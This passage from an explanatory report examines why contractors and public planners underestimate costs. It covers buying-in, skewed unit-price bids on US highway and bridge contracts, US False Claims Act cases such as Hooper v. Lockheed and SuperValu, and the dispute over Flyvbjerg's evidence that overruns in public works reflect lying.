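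The broadest evidence also supports more competition. Currier (2025), in *Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure*, used 1.3 million bids from nearly all state highway auctions between 2002 and 2024. The number of bidders can depend on how attractive a job is, so she isolated the effect of competition by using the arrival of firms from other states and their distance from the work. An additional bidder lowered the winning bid by about 10 percent on average. If bidders ignored the winner's curse, prices would also fall as more of them bid, but probably not by this much. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, going from three bidders to four lowers the average winning estimate by only 2 percent. Most of Currier's 10 percent therefore probably comes from thinner profits and from cheaper firms winning. New Jersey's pattern may still hold for particular kinds of work, but her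 result makes it look unusual.

*Construction Bidding and the Winner's Curse*, a game-theoretic study of bidding in California, defines the curse as winning with an underestimated bid. It argues that the curse can compound when a general contractor takes bids from subcontractors before making its own. If each trade's lowest quote is too low, the general contractor's estimate will be too low even if it makes no errors of its own. A fixed-price subcontract passes the loss to the subcontractor, but only while the subcontractor stays in business. A buyer looking only at the price could not tell whether the underestimate was deliberate.

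The statistical studies of New Jersey, Oklahoma and the national highway market have much the same difficulty. Economists infer contractors' costs from their bids by assuming that each firm bid to maximize its profit on the contract as written. De Silva and Rosa explicitly leave later renegotiation out of their model. A firm that bids 90 for a job it expects to cost 100, because it counts on 15 from change orders, would look in these data like a firm with low costs.

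## Why would a contractor knowingly bid below its expected cost?

A firm that bids $90 million for a job it expects to cost $100 million has to recover the missing $10 million somewhere else. It can look to changes in the work, to later contracts, or to the benefit of keeping a rival out of the market. Winning at that price is worthwhile if

profit from changes and claims + value of later work or of keeping a rival out > planned loss.

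Every term on the left is an expected value. Suppose the firm expects the buyer to order changes priced at $30 million. The extra work will cost $22 million and arguing over it another $2 million, which leaves a profit of $6 million. The firm also sees a 40 percent chance of a follow-on contract that would earn it $15 million, which adds an average of $6 million. The total of $12 million exceeds the planned loss of $10 million, so the job is worth $2 million to the firm.

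If the firm bid 104 instead, it would earn 4 on the original work plus the same 12, or 16 in all. But if it would win only 5 percent of the time at 104 and 60 percent of the time at 90, the higher bid would earn 0.8 on average and the lower one 1.2.

Rivals that expect the same changes will lower their bids too, until little of the 12 remains as profit. A firm that refused to count on change orders would then seldom win. The buyer may pay no more in total than it would have with a higher bid and cheaper changes, but its budget will be wrong from the start.

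The value of keeping a rival out is the hardest part to quantify. When Boeing bid below cost for the US Air Force's new tanker aircraft, its main rival was Airbus's parent company.

A contractor can sometimes gain from bidding below its expected cost even without a plan to recover the difference later. If a job is expected to cost $100 million, but $12 million of that is rent and salaries the firm will pay whether or not it wins, the job adds only $88 million to its costs. Winning at $90 million would leave the firm $2 million better off than if its crews stood idle.

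### Contract type, switching and bankruptcy

The size of the planned loss depends on the contract. Suppose the firm's bid of 90 consists of a stated cost of 82 and a profit of 8, and the work costs 100, as the firm expected. Under a firm fixed price, it loses 10. Under a fixed-price incentive contract in which the buyer pays 60 percent of overruns, the formula gives a price of 100.8, but a ceiling at 120 percent of the stated cost would limit the price to 98.4, and the firm would lose 1.6. Under cost reimbursement with a fixed fee of 8, the buyer pays 108, so the firm avoids a loss without any change orders, as long as the buyer believes the stated cost of 82. Stating 82 while expecting 100 is strategic misrepresentation.

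How much the contractor can charge for changes depends on how easily the buyer could replace it. After the award, replacing it means paying a second firm to learn the job and waiting while it does. Suppose the contractor charges $30 million for changes that another firm would do for $24 million, but switching would cost the buyer $8 million. The buyer will accept any price below $32 million. If switching cost only $1 million, the contractor could charge no more than $25 million and would make $1 million on the changes instead of $6 million. Its expected gains would fall from $12 million to $7 million, and the low bid would no longer be profitable.

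A firm that can go bankrupt may profit from a low bid even without changes or later work. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost 80 or 120, so its expected cost is 100. At a price of 90, the firm gains 10 in the good case and loses 30 in the bad one, for an average loss of 10. But if the firm has only 5 to lose, it gains 2.5 on average, and the buyer or the firm's creditors bear the other 25 in the bad case. Hansen and Lott suspected this kind of gamble in laboratory auctions. Public buyers often protect themselves by requiring a bond, which is another company's guarantee to pay if the contractor fails. A large contractor has too much to lose to go bankrupt over one job, but it can still threaten to stop work, and a buyer that badly needs the result may pay more to keep the job going.

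### The US rule on buying in

The FAR's definition of buying-in covers only firms that expect to recover the loss from the buyer, so it excludes a firm that accepts a loss only to keep a rival out. *Subpart 3.5* (2026), which contains the definition, requires contracting officers, who award and manage government contracts, to keep the contractor from recovering its loss through the pricing of change orders or of follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis, but it doesn't forbid buying-in itself. It also advises the government to get a price at the outset for as much of the programme as is practical, through multiyear contracts or options at agreed prices. In the example above, an option on the follow-on contract, priced while the firm still had competitors, would remove much of the 6 it hoped to gain from later work.

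The rule is hard to apply because the officer has to know that the contractor planned a loss, and the contractor has no reason to say so. It also does little about necessary changes that the contractor prices at a normal profit, and enough of those could still make the original bid worthwhile.

The rule has survived a rewrite of the whole regulation that began in 2025. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, posted replacement text for Part 3 on 11 September 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text for Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, 2025). The new *Part 3* keeps the definition and the officers' duties, with changes only to cross-references and punctuation. Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the council's replacement texts. In June 2026 the council began the formal process of making them permanent, and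 Wiley Rein describes the proposed changes to Part 3 as "primarily stylistic".

### Prices that anticipate changes

A contractor can count on profit from changes only if it can predict them. Road contracts are a good test of this because US states record both the quantities they expected and the quantities the contractor used. About 40 states buy this work through unit-price bids. The state's engineers list the items and estimate how much of each the job will take, and each bidder names a price per unit. The bidder with the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins, but the state pays for the quantities used.

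A bidder that spots an error in the estimated quantities can raise its price on items that will exceed the estimate and lower it on items that will fall short. Economists call this skewing. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2006) gives the example of a bidder that expects the job to take more asphalt and less sidewalk than the state has estimated.

| | State's estimate | Bidder's forecast | Ordinary price | Skewed price |
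|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total bid | | | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Expected payment | | | $813,250 | $833,250 |

Skewing earns the contractor another $20,000 without making the bid less competitive. The contractor could also give up some of that money to lower its total and improve its chance of winning. Nothing in the skewed bid is false, since the contractor will charge the prices it lists and the state supplied the wrong quantities. But the contractor profits from an error it noticed and didn't point out.

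#### What changes cost on California highways

Bajari and colleagues collected 1,938 bids on 414 paving contracts that California awarded in 1999 and 2000. The state's final payment exceeded the winning bid by $155,092 on average, or about 5 percent, though on some contracts the difference was more than 50 percent. On average, the winner could have bid $191,516 more and still won. So on a typical contract, the extra payments were not large compared with what the winner gave up by bidding as low as it did.

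Changes also cost contractors money beyond the price of the extra work. One of the three economists saw this as a student working on a road crew. The crew was laying hot asphalt over an old concrete highway when the sealer in the concrete's cracks began exploding through the new surface. Labourers had to dig the sealer out of thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks queued for up to an hour to unload. The contractor wanted to use more machinery, the state wanted handwork, and they argued at length over who should pay.

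To estimate these costs, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) compared bids with the changes that followed. If payments for extra work were pure profit, a bidder that expected another dollar of them would cut its bid by a dollar to improve its chance of winning. If changes also bring disruption and renegotiation, it will cut its bid by less. They put the cost of disruption and renegotiation at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. In their 2006 draft, they had put it at about 10 percent and found that skewing made only a modest difference to contractors' margins.

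This looks like ordinary competition. Firms that expect costly disruption raise their bids to cover it, so the state pays more. Disruption also makes change orders worth less to a contractor than their price, which makes buying in less attractive. The estimates have two weaknesses, though. Bajari and colleagues assumed that bidders could foresee the changes, at least on average, and did not test this separately. They also left out contracts that the state did not give to the lowest bidder, about 5 percent of paving jobs. Industry sources told them that a low bid was most likely passed over because it was heavily skewed, so the sample probably lacks some of the most aggressive bids.

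#### Skewed prices on Massachusetts bridges

In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019) tested bidders' foresight more directly by checking whether bidders charged more than the market price for items whose quantities later exceeded the estimates. Their data on bridge maintenance contracts in Massachusetts included each bidder's price for each item (67 items in the median auction), the state's estimate of the market price, and the estimated and actual quantities.

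*The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the version that Bolotnyy and Vasserman published in 2023, reports that bidders from first to fifth place skewed their bids, pricing items higher when the state had underestimated the quantity and lower when it had overestimated it. The pattern was strongest among the winners, so predicting the state's errors probably helps a firm win. Quantities and total spending sometimes exceeded the state's estimates but often fell short of them. Skewing can be profitable in either case, so it doesn't show that the original total was too low.

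A bidder that cared only about average profit would skew its prices much further, putting nearly all of its bid on the item it expected to run over most and charging almost nothing for the rest. Few bids looked like this, even though Massachusetts had never successfully enforced its right to reject heavily skewed bids. Bidders also put less of their revenue on items whose quantities were hard to predict. Bolotnyy and Vasserman conclude that contractors were limiting their risk, much as an investor does by holding many stocks instead of one.

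The unit-price contract also works as insurance, since the state pays for whatever quantities the job needs. Bolotnyy and Vasserman simulated what would happen if Massachusetts asked for a single fixed price instead. Contractors would raise their bids to cover the added risk, and the state's spending on the median contract would rise by 42 percent. When the simulation let contractors renegotiate the fixed price afterwards, the increase was only 8.5 or 14 percent, depending on the two sides' bargaining power. Bidders accept a lower price when they expect that they can renegotiate it, and they may rely on renegotiation only to protect themselves against bad luck.

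A contractor could deceive the state if it can influence the quantities. If it has put a high price on asphalt, it gains by persuading the state's engineer that the road needs more of it. In Massachusetts, a state manager on site has to approve every change, and officials told Bolotnyy and Vasserman that contractors had little influence. But winners had bid unusually low on some items, such as traffic signs, that the job then didn't use, which suggests that they had planned from the start to use a substitute. Bolotnyy and Vasserman can't tell from the data whether contractors influenced the quantities or just forecast them well. When they assumed, as a check, that contractors had deliberately caused every overrun that benefited them, their estimate of the extra cost of a single fixed price fell by only about 30 percent.

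### From rational to common

Changes could be worth much more to a contractor on a complicated project with an unfinished design than on road and bridge repairs, which are fairly standard jobs. Boston's Big Dig, a highway project, had 12,000 contract changes, which added $1.6 billion to its cost. Some of its designs relied on maps that left out a sports arena. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) studied private building contracts in Northern California and concluded that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few firms are available to bid. It also suggests that auctions discourage buyers and contractors from talking to each other. A contractor that notices an error like the missing arena while competing on price has a reason not to mention it until it has won the job.

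A below-cost bid can therefore be rational, and some bidders can predict changes well enough to profit from them. How often contractors buy in is hard to measure, because it depends on what each firm privately expected when it bid. High profits from change orders don't prove that the firm had planned on them, since the buyer may have changed its mind. A heavy loss doesn't rule out buying in, because the firm may have been too optimistic about the changes and later contracts it would get. When several firms are willing to buy in, the most optimistic of them is likely to bid lowest. Neither the California study nor the Massachusetts one was designed to count the winners that had bid below their expected cost.

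## How can a deliberately low estimate be told from an honest one?

Contractors rarely reveal what they actually expect a job to cost, so we have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a low estimate was deliberate. The table lists six kinds of evidence and what we would expect to see if only deliberate underestimation, or only honest optimism, were the cause.

| Evidence | Strategic misrepresentation | Optimism bias | Selection of the lowest bid |
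|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of error | Low when a low figure pays, high when a high one does | Low | Winning estimates low, all estimates together about right |
| A different internal estimate | A higher one, on paper or in someone's head | None that the firm believes | None |
| Response to changed incentives | Error shrinks or reverses at once | Error shrinks somewhat when accuracy pays | Little change while the lowest bid still wins |
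| Timing of bad news | Soon after the buyer has committed itself | When the problems become obvious | When the true costs emerge |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the buyer | Whoever the contract makes pay | Whoever the contract makes pay |
| Accuracy with feedback | No better while a low figure still pays | Better if feedback is quick and clear | Better as bidders learn to add an allowance |

All three explanations predict that the winning estimate will be too low, so an overrun is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. The direction of error is more informative when a firm also makes estimates that it would like to be high. PubKGroup describes a lawsuit against Wolf Creek, which did maintenance work for NASA. NASA always issued the contracts for exactly the amount Wolf Creek had estimated, so a higher estimate brought in more money. The firm that sued alleged that Wolf Creek had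 grossly inflated the hours for jobs that should have taken only a few. The court found the allegation adequate but did not find that it was true. Optimists would have estimated too few hours for those jobs, so consistently high estimates would point to strategy.

A buyer can fairly easily check whether an overrun came mainly from choosing a low bidder. It subtracts the cost of any work it added after the award from the final cost, then compares the result with the losing bids. If the result is far above even the highest bid, choosing a low bidder can't be the main reason for the overrun.

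Responses to changed incentives and feedback distinguish deliberate from honest underestimates less well than the table suggests. Experiments that Brunnermeier and colleagues summarize showed that incentives also change sincere forecasts, so better estimates after a buyer starts penalizing overruns would fit either explanation. The speed of the improvement may help distinguish them, because a contractor that was lying already has the better number and can supply it immediately, while an optimist has to learn it. Errors that persist for decades could come from deceit or from a firm never having compared its old bids with its accounts.

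A contractor's losses are also ambiguous evidence, because a contractor that buys in, bidding low on purpose and planning to recover the money later, can fail to recover it. A heavy loss is better evidence of an honest estimate when the contractor had no realistic way to recover it.

The timing of bad news can be more useful, because engineering problems don't usually arise on the buyer's schedule. A contractor that raises its forecast in the month after a funding vote may have found a problem that month. If it does so on one contract after another, coincidence becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then, the pattern may be innocent, since firms often review their forecasts at the same milestones the buyer uses to make decisions.

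The best single piece of evidence that an estimate was deliberately low is a second, higher estimate that the firm kept to itself. But large firms produce many figures for one job, including worst cases and targets. Even partners can differ: the two companies building the US Navy's A-12 aircraft reported different losses on it. A higher figure is evidence of deceit only if the people who submitted the lower one believed the higher one.

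### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence should change an overseer's mind according to how much more often it turns up in deliberate cases than in honest ones. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (frequency in deliberate cases ÷ frequency in honest cases).

The numbers in the next table are invented. "Honest" covers both optimism and selection. The last two columns give the probability that the estimate was deliberately low, for overseers who initially put that probability at 50 percent and 10 percent.

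| Finding | Deliberate cases | Honest cases | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job overran | 95% | 90% | 51% | 10% |
| A search finds a hidden higher estimate | 40% | 2% | 95% | 69% |
| The same search finds none | 60% | 98% | 38% | 6% |
| A much weaker search finds none | 96% | 99.8% | 49% | 10% |

The overrun raises the first overseer's probability that the estimate was deliberately low by only one percentage point, because honest estimates overrun nearly as often as deliberately low ones. Ten overruns by the same contractor would raise it only to 63 percent, and even that figure wrongly treats the overruns as independent evidence. A firm of sincere optimists would overrun all ten times because of the same optimism.

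The hidden estimate is 20 times as common in deliberate cases as in honest ones, so finding it raises her probability that the low estimate was deliberate to 95 percent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that honest firms leave figures that look incriminating in their files only 2 percent of the time. If they did so 10 percent of the time, the same discovery would raise her probability to only 80 percent.

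Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something, and how much weaker depends on the search. The first search in the table assumes that somebody can force the contractor to hand over its files and its staff to testify. The weaker search is one tenth as likely to turn up a hidden estimate, and a buyer who can only ask probably has an even smaller chance. When the weaker search finds nothing, the probability falls only from 50 to 49 percent. An overseer who has never seen a contractor's internal figures therefore has almost no evidence that they match the ones she received.

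### How courts draw the line

Courts can compel documents, and they need a rule for when a wrong estimate is fraudulent. Under the False Claims Act, the plaintiff must prove that a claim was false and that the defendant knew it.

#### Hooper v. Lockheed Martin

The appeals court rejected Lockheed's argument that an estimate is a judgment and so can't be false. It relied on an earlier case, Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River, which concerned a claim that a contractor had knowingly underestimated training costs. The reasoning, quoted in *Going Low* (2012), an article by the law firm Wiley Rein, is that someone who gives an estimate implies that he "knows no facts which would preclude such an opinion" and that he does know facts that justify it. Lockheed's $432.7 million estimate was therefore partly a statement about what Lockheed knew.

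Hooper had little direct evidence, because he joined the company after the award and had heard about the bid from colleagues. His case depended on Mike Allen's testimony about the pressure to lower estimates. Allen also described a different contract, on which he had told his supervisors, "This is the real cost." He claimed they dismissed him from the meeting, and he later learned that Lockheed had cut the figure by almost half and won the contract.

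A second estimate like this would distinguish deceit from optimism, but it was made for another job. On the launch contract, Lockheed's offer fell only from $439.2 million to $432.7 million, or 1.5 percent, and Allen had no part in that cut. The appeals judges were deciding only whether Hooper deserved a trial, so they read the evidence in his favour. *Going Low* objects that the Air Force could hardly have been deceived, because its own evaluators had already called some of Lockheed's inputs optimistic.

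*Victory for Lockheed Martin in Qui Tam Jury Trial* (2014), written by Lockheed's lawyers at Crowell & Moring, reports the verdict of a six-day trial in 2014. The jury unanimously found that neither the original estimates nor the later ones for changes the Air Force ordered were false statements. The firm credits this partly to testimony from Air Force staff. The judge refused a new trial that June, according to Law360's *Nyle J. Hooper et al v. Lockheed Martin Corporation*.

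Lockheed's lawyers put the final contract value at $883 million. Hooper had asked for about $450 million, the whole difference between that and the original estimate. This claim assumes an honest estimate would have saved the Air Force that much. Given a higher estimate, the Air Force might have chosen another bidder or ordered less. But under a cost-reimbursement contract, it would have paid Lockheed the same amount for the same work, whatever the estimate.

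Another court had been more lenient towards a contractor accused of bidding low on a construction job in the hope of recovering the money later. Crowell & Moring's *Intentional Low Bid Is Not A False Claim* (2004) reports that the trial judge in the case, Bettis v. Odebrecht, accepted that a false estimate could support a fraud claim, but held that knowingly bidding too low did not. Roads & Bridges' *Aiming low raises questions* quotes the judge as also requiring a demand for money "to which the contractor is not legitimately entitled". On this view, a firm that deliberately bids low and then profits from justified change orders has not committed fraud. The appeals court also ruled for Odebrecht, though on the facts of the case.

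Hooper and Bettis are easier to reconcile if one separates the price a firm offers from the cost it says it expects. Some lawyers reject the idea of a false estimate altogether. Crowell & Moring argued in an article criticizing Harrison that truth or falsity depends on objective proof, whatever the estimator believed. A contractor's secret higher estimate would then be irrelevant to whether the lower one was false.

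#### Omnicare

The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view of opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing-home residents. When it sold shares to the public, it told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The funds did not accuse Omnicare of lying, because the securities law they used doesn't require proof of intent.

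Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But anyone who gives an opinion also states one fact, that she holds it. Kagan's example is a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. Her statement is still true if a rival has overtaken them without her knowledge, but it is false if she knows that they come second. She may also be liable for any false claim she makes in support, such as saying that the televisions use a patented technology when they don't.

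An opinion can also mislead by leaving out how the speaker formed it. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company asked a lawyer and that its lawyers didn't advise the opposite, but not that everyone agreed. A company need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior ones approved. Kagan added that a more specific opinion suggests more research. Someone who believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse has presumably checked more carefully than someone who believes there are enough.

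Omnicare is about securities, so it applies to contractors' bids only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A buyer who sees a figure like $432.7 million would assume that somebody had priced the work. If the contractor priced nothing and picked the number to beat a rival, or picked it after most of its estimators had advised twice as much, the buyer could be misled even if the chief executive sincerely believed in the number. Bettis had accused Odebrecht of something similar, reaffirming its bid without having measured the quantities of work involved. The omission rule can therefore apply to some honest optimists, though probably not to a contractor that failed to mention one pessimistic estimator whom six colleagues had outvoted.

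The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out anything important. The case ended in a proposed $20 million settlement, which a judge preliminarily approved in March 2019, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Approval of $20M Omnicare Securities Class Action Settlement Granted* (2019).

#### SuperValu

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) concerned whether a defendant knew that a claim was false. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, often pay pharmacies no more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. Whistleblowers alleged that SuperValu had offered many customers discounts for years while reporting its higher retail prices. They had evidence that the company believed it should have reported the discounted prices and had tried to hide them.

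The lower courts had ruled for SuperValu because the phrase was ambiguous. They held that SuperValu's own belief didn't matter if a reasonable person could have read the phrase as allowing the retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a defendant's knowledge depends on what it thought when it submitted the claim, not on an interpretation its lawyers devise afterwards.

The same reasoning would matter a great deal to contractors if courts applied it to estimates. Suppose a contractor states a cost of 100 while its managers expect 150, and an expert later testifies that a competent estimator could have reached 100. The expert may well be right, but the managers would still have known that 100 was not their estimate.

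The False Claims Act also covers people who are not certain that their statements are false. The justices defined "deliberate ignorance" as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding finding out. "Reckless disregard" means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and making the claim anyway. These definitions cover some cases of motivated self-deception but probably not others. An estimator who suspects that her number is too low, and avoids checking the old accounts for that reason, could be liable, but one who has talked herself out of every doubt probably could not, even if the same pressure from above produced both numbers.

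SuperValu nevertheless won the trial in 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025), the judge told the jury that the whistleblowers had to prove both that the company knew its claims were false and that those claims had cost the government money. The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the whistleblowers had not proved any damage. JD Supra's *SuperValu* explains that the judge then refused their request for a penalty on each false claim, which wouldn't have depended on damage. Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025) reported in November that she had also denied a new trial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2026) lists an appeal as pending.

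In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had challenged the jury's finding that it acted knowingly. The allegation was that falsely low reported prices had led to underpayments to Medicaid (Illinois State Bar Association, *Streck v. Eli Lilly and Company*, 2025). Like SuperValu's, these reports were about prices, which jurors can compare with sales records. A forecast is harder to judge because there is no actual cost to compare it with when the contractor makes it.

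### Which cases come to light

Court cases are a poor guide to how common deliberate underestimates are, because they can make deceit look far too common or far too rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contractors submit 1,000 low estimates, of which 100 are deliberate and 900 honest. If 10 percent of the deliberate estimates and 1 percent of the honest ones reach court, 10 of the cases will be deliberate and 9 honest. Someone who read only those cases would conclude that about half of all low estimates were deliberate, when the true share is 10 percent. If documents then prove deceit in 4 of the 10 deliberate cases, someone who counted only proven deceit among all the low estimates would put the share at 4 in 1,000.

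For a case to reach court, someone inside the company usually has to talk, and how bad the estimate was matters little. Lockheed had fired Hooper after he investigated the bid, and the accusers in the NASA maintenance case had recordings of staff discussing how they inflated their estimates. Securities regulators can also demand a company's files, as in the US accounting case against CSC, a supplier to the UK's National Programme for IT, but they are concerned with what the company told its investors.

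A deliberately low estimate is least likely to be exposed when it suits both sides, because the buyer has no reason to complain. Mondaq describes the case of Veridyne, a contractor that knowingly gave a US transport agency an estimate that was too low. A court found that the agency was "fully aware" of this and had encouraged it, because the low figure spared the agency a new competition for the work. Veridyne still had to pay $1.9 million in penalties, so a buyer's knowledge doesn't always protect the contractor.

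Verdicts and settlements are also hard to count, because they don't always show whether a company knew its claims were false. SuperValu won even though the jury found that it had knowingly made false claims, and Omnicare's settlement left open what its executives had known. In a tally of wins and losses, SuperValu would count as vindicated, and Omnicare's settlement would either count as an admission or be left out.

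The False Claims Act also covers only some deliberate underestimates, because it applies to claims for federal money, and an official who understates the cost of a railway to get it approved may never submit one. Researchers who suspect deceit at the approval stage have mostly had to look for evidence in the statistics of finished projects and in interviews with planners.

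## Do overruns in public infrastructure show that forecasters lie?

The best-known argument that overruns show forecasters lie comes from Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*. They studied 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998, and compared each project's final construction cost with its budget at the time of the decision to build, adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the budget in 86 percent of the projects. The average overrun, including projects that came in under budget, was 28 percent.

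| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached their conclusion by elimination. They began with technical error, such as poor data or ground conditions that nobody could foresee. Such errors should make estimates too high about as often as too low, which would give about 129 overruns in 258 projects, plus or minus about 8. There were about 222 overruns. Technical errors should also shrink as methods improve, but the researchers found no sign of improvement over about 70 years.

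They then considered optimism, which would produce low estimates, but they did not find it credible that a whole profession could deceive itself for 70 years. Promoters gain when a project wins approval and seldom suffer when it overruns, so perhaps the profession had learned that low estimates were to its advantage. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they did not claim "final proof".

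A finding of no improvement is weak evidence that forecasters lied. Only 111 of the projects had a known decision date, and their overruns varied so much that a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. Projects may also have become harder to estimate as methods got better. The planning fallacy can persist despite experience, so it could plausibly have lasted for decades.

Differences in overruns between types of project are also ambiguous evidence of lying. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that roads overran less because US highway money mostly reaches the states by formula, whereas railways, bridges and tunnels more often have to win votes. But a tunnel is also harder to price than a road, even for an honest estimator.

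### Honest forecasts and chosen projects

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) identified a different flaw in the claim that honest errors should balance out. Errors may balance across all the projects a government considers, but nobody learns the true cost of the ones it rejects.

Suppose four road schemes would each cost 100 and bring the same benefits. The forecasters' estimates are 80, 90, 110 and 120, which are right on average. The government can afford two roads and picks the two with the lowest estimates. It budgets 170 and pays 200, an overrun of 18 percent, and both roads go over budget. If it had built only the road with the lowest estimate, the overrun would have been 25 percent. This is the winner's curse again, applied to projects instead of bidders. The two schemes with estimates that were too high never get built, so they don't appear in the overrun statistics.

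As with bidders, the effect is weaker when true costs differ. If two of the schemes would cost 60 each and the other two 140 each, errors of 10 either way could not change which ones the government picks, so its choice would not favour underestimated schemes.

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove this in a general form. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast of it, where forecasts are right on average over all candidates:

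average of (Y − X) = 0.

If the government builds the projects whose forecast Y exceeds some threshold, then among the projects it builds

average of (Y − X) > 0,

and a higher threshold makes the gap larger. The forecast need not decide the matter alone. Politics and chance can play a part, as long as a better forecast makes approval more likely. Choosing by forecast is still worthwhile, because the chosen projects are better on average than the rejected ones. They are just not as good as they looked.

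Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 schemes with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen schemes overran by about 15 percent on average when typical errors were about 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when errors were about 50 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 percent, so honest forecasts could produce overruns of the size researchers observe.

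The frequency of overruns is harder to explain by selection. A rough calculation from the Swedish simulation suggests that when the average overrun is 30 percent, nearly 40 percent of the chosen schemes should still come in on or under budget. In the 258-project study, only 14 percent did. The gap would be smaller if the competing schemes were closer in value, since most winners would then be chosen because their costs happened to be underestimated. Selection could therefore fully explain the overruns only if the candidates were more alike than the Swedish ones or the competition was tougher.

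Eliasson and Fosgerau say they refute Flyvbjerg's argument and not his conclusion. They object only to inferring deliberate deception from the overruns. In a later version of the paper, *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), they add that there is "substantial evidence" of such deception.

### What planners admitted

The more direct evidence comes from the people who made the forecasts. In the 1980s Martin Wachs, an American transport scholar, interviewed public officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that in case after case the interviewees told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started.

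One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering the cost estimate and raising the passenger forecast for a project because a local elected official wanted to win a federal grant. The finished line cost more and carried fewer people than forecast. When the press asked the official what had gone wrong, he replied that he "had to rely on the forecasts made by our staff".

Some who admitted to underestimating costs said they did it to save public money, since contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this a "noble lie" but argue that it probably wastes money, because a falsely low estimate can lead to a project that isn't worth building or that displaces a better one.

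Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI later carried out similar interviews with public officials, planners and consultants in Britain. In his inaugural lecture at Delft University of Technology, *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg (2007) quotes several of them. One was the local planner quoted above, who said that planners often know the real costs. Another described approval as a test that a project must pass: "You are in, when you are in." A third said that promoters stress the benefits because they know their project is competing for scarce money.

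These interviews show that some forecasters knowingly gave false figures. Wachs's planner described changing particular numbers on a particular project, and it is hard to see how he could have done that in good faith. The British remarks are less direct evidence, because they describe what planners know and what the system rewards. A planner could say all of that without ever having submitted an estimate he did not believe.

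It is less clear how common the practice was. Wachs called the abuse "nearly universal", but he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and his sample was small. People who talk about a failed forecast years later may also prefer to say that a politician made them do it than that they got it wrong. The British study was not entirely independent of his, because Wachs had supervised Flyvbjerg's doctorate. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves thought that the next step should be to question many forecasters about many projects.

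### Optimism or political pressure?

By 2007 Flyvbjerg was giving optimism a larger role. In the Delft lecture he argued that optimism explains overruns best where political and organizational pressure is low, and that strategic misrepresentation explains them best where pressure is high, as it usually is for large public projects. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but he had not measured the pressure on each project and compared it with the overrun.

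The lecture contains figures that could help test it. On 25 rail projects, passenger numbers were on average 51 percent below forecast. On 183 road projects, traffic was on average 9.5 percent above forecast, and forecasts were too high about as often as too low. If planners were simply optimistic about whatever they planned, they should have overestimated road traffic too. Selection should also have led to overestimates for roads, at least if the forecasts influenced which roads got built. Political pressure fits the figures better if rail promoters needed high passenger forecasts to win funding and road promoters did not.

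This is probably the best statistical evidence in Flyvbjerg's work for something other than honest error, but it has limits. Planners of a new metro have fewer similar cases to learn from than planners of another stretch of motorway. Road costs also overran by 20 percent on average, so whatever kept the traffic forecasts unbiased did not prevent bias in the budgets.

### The dispute over the sample and the baseline

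In 2018 two construction researchers in Australia, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, attacked the 2002 study in "Debunking fake news in a post-truth era". They accept that overruns are common and that deception sometimes plays a part, but say that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes their paper at length. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied in the same journal with *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), accusing the two critics of fourteen statistical errors.

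#### Are 258 projects enough?

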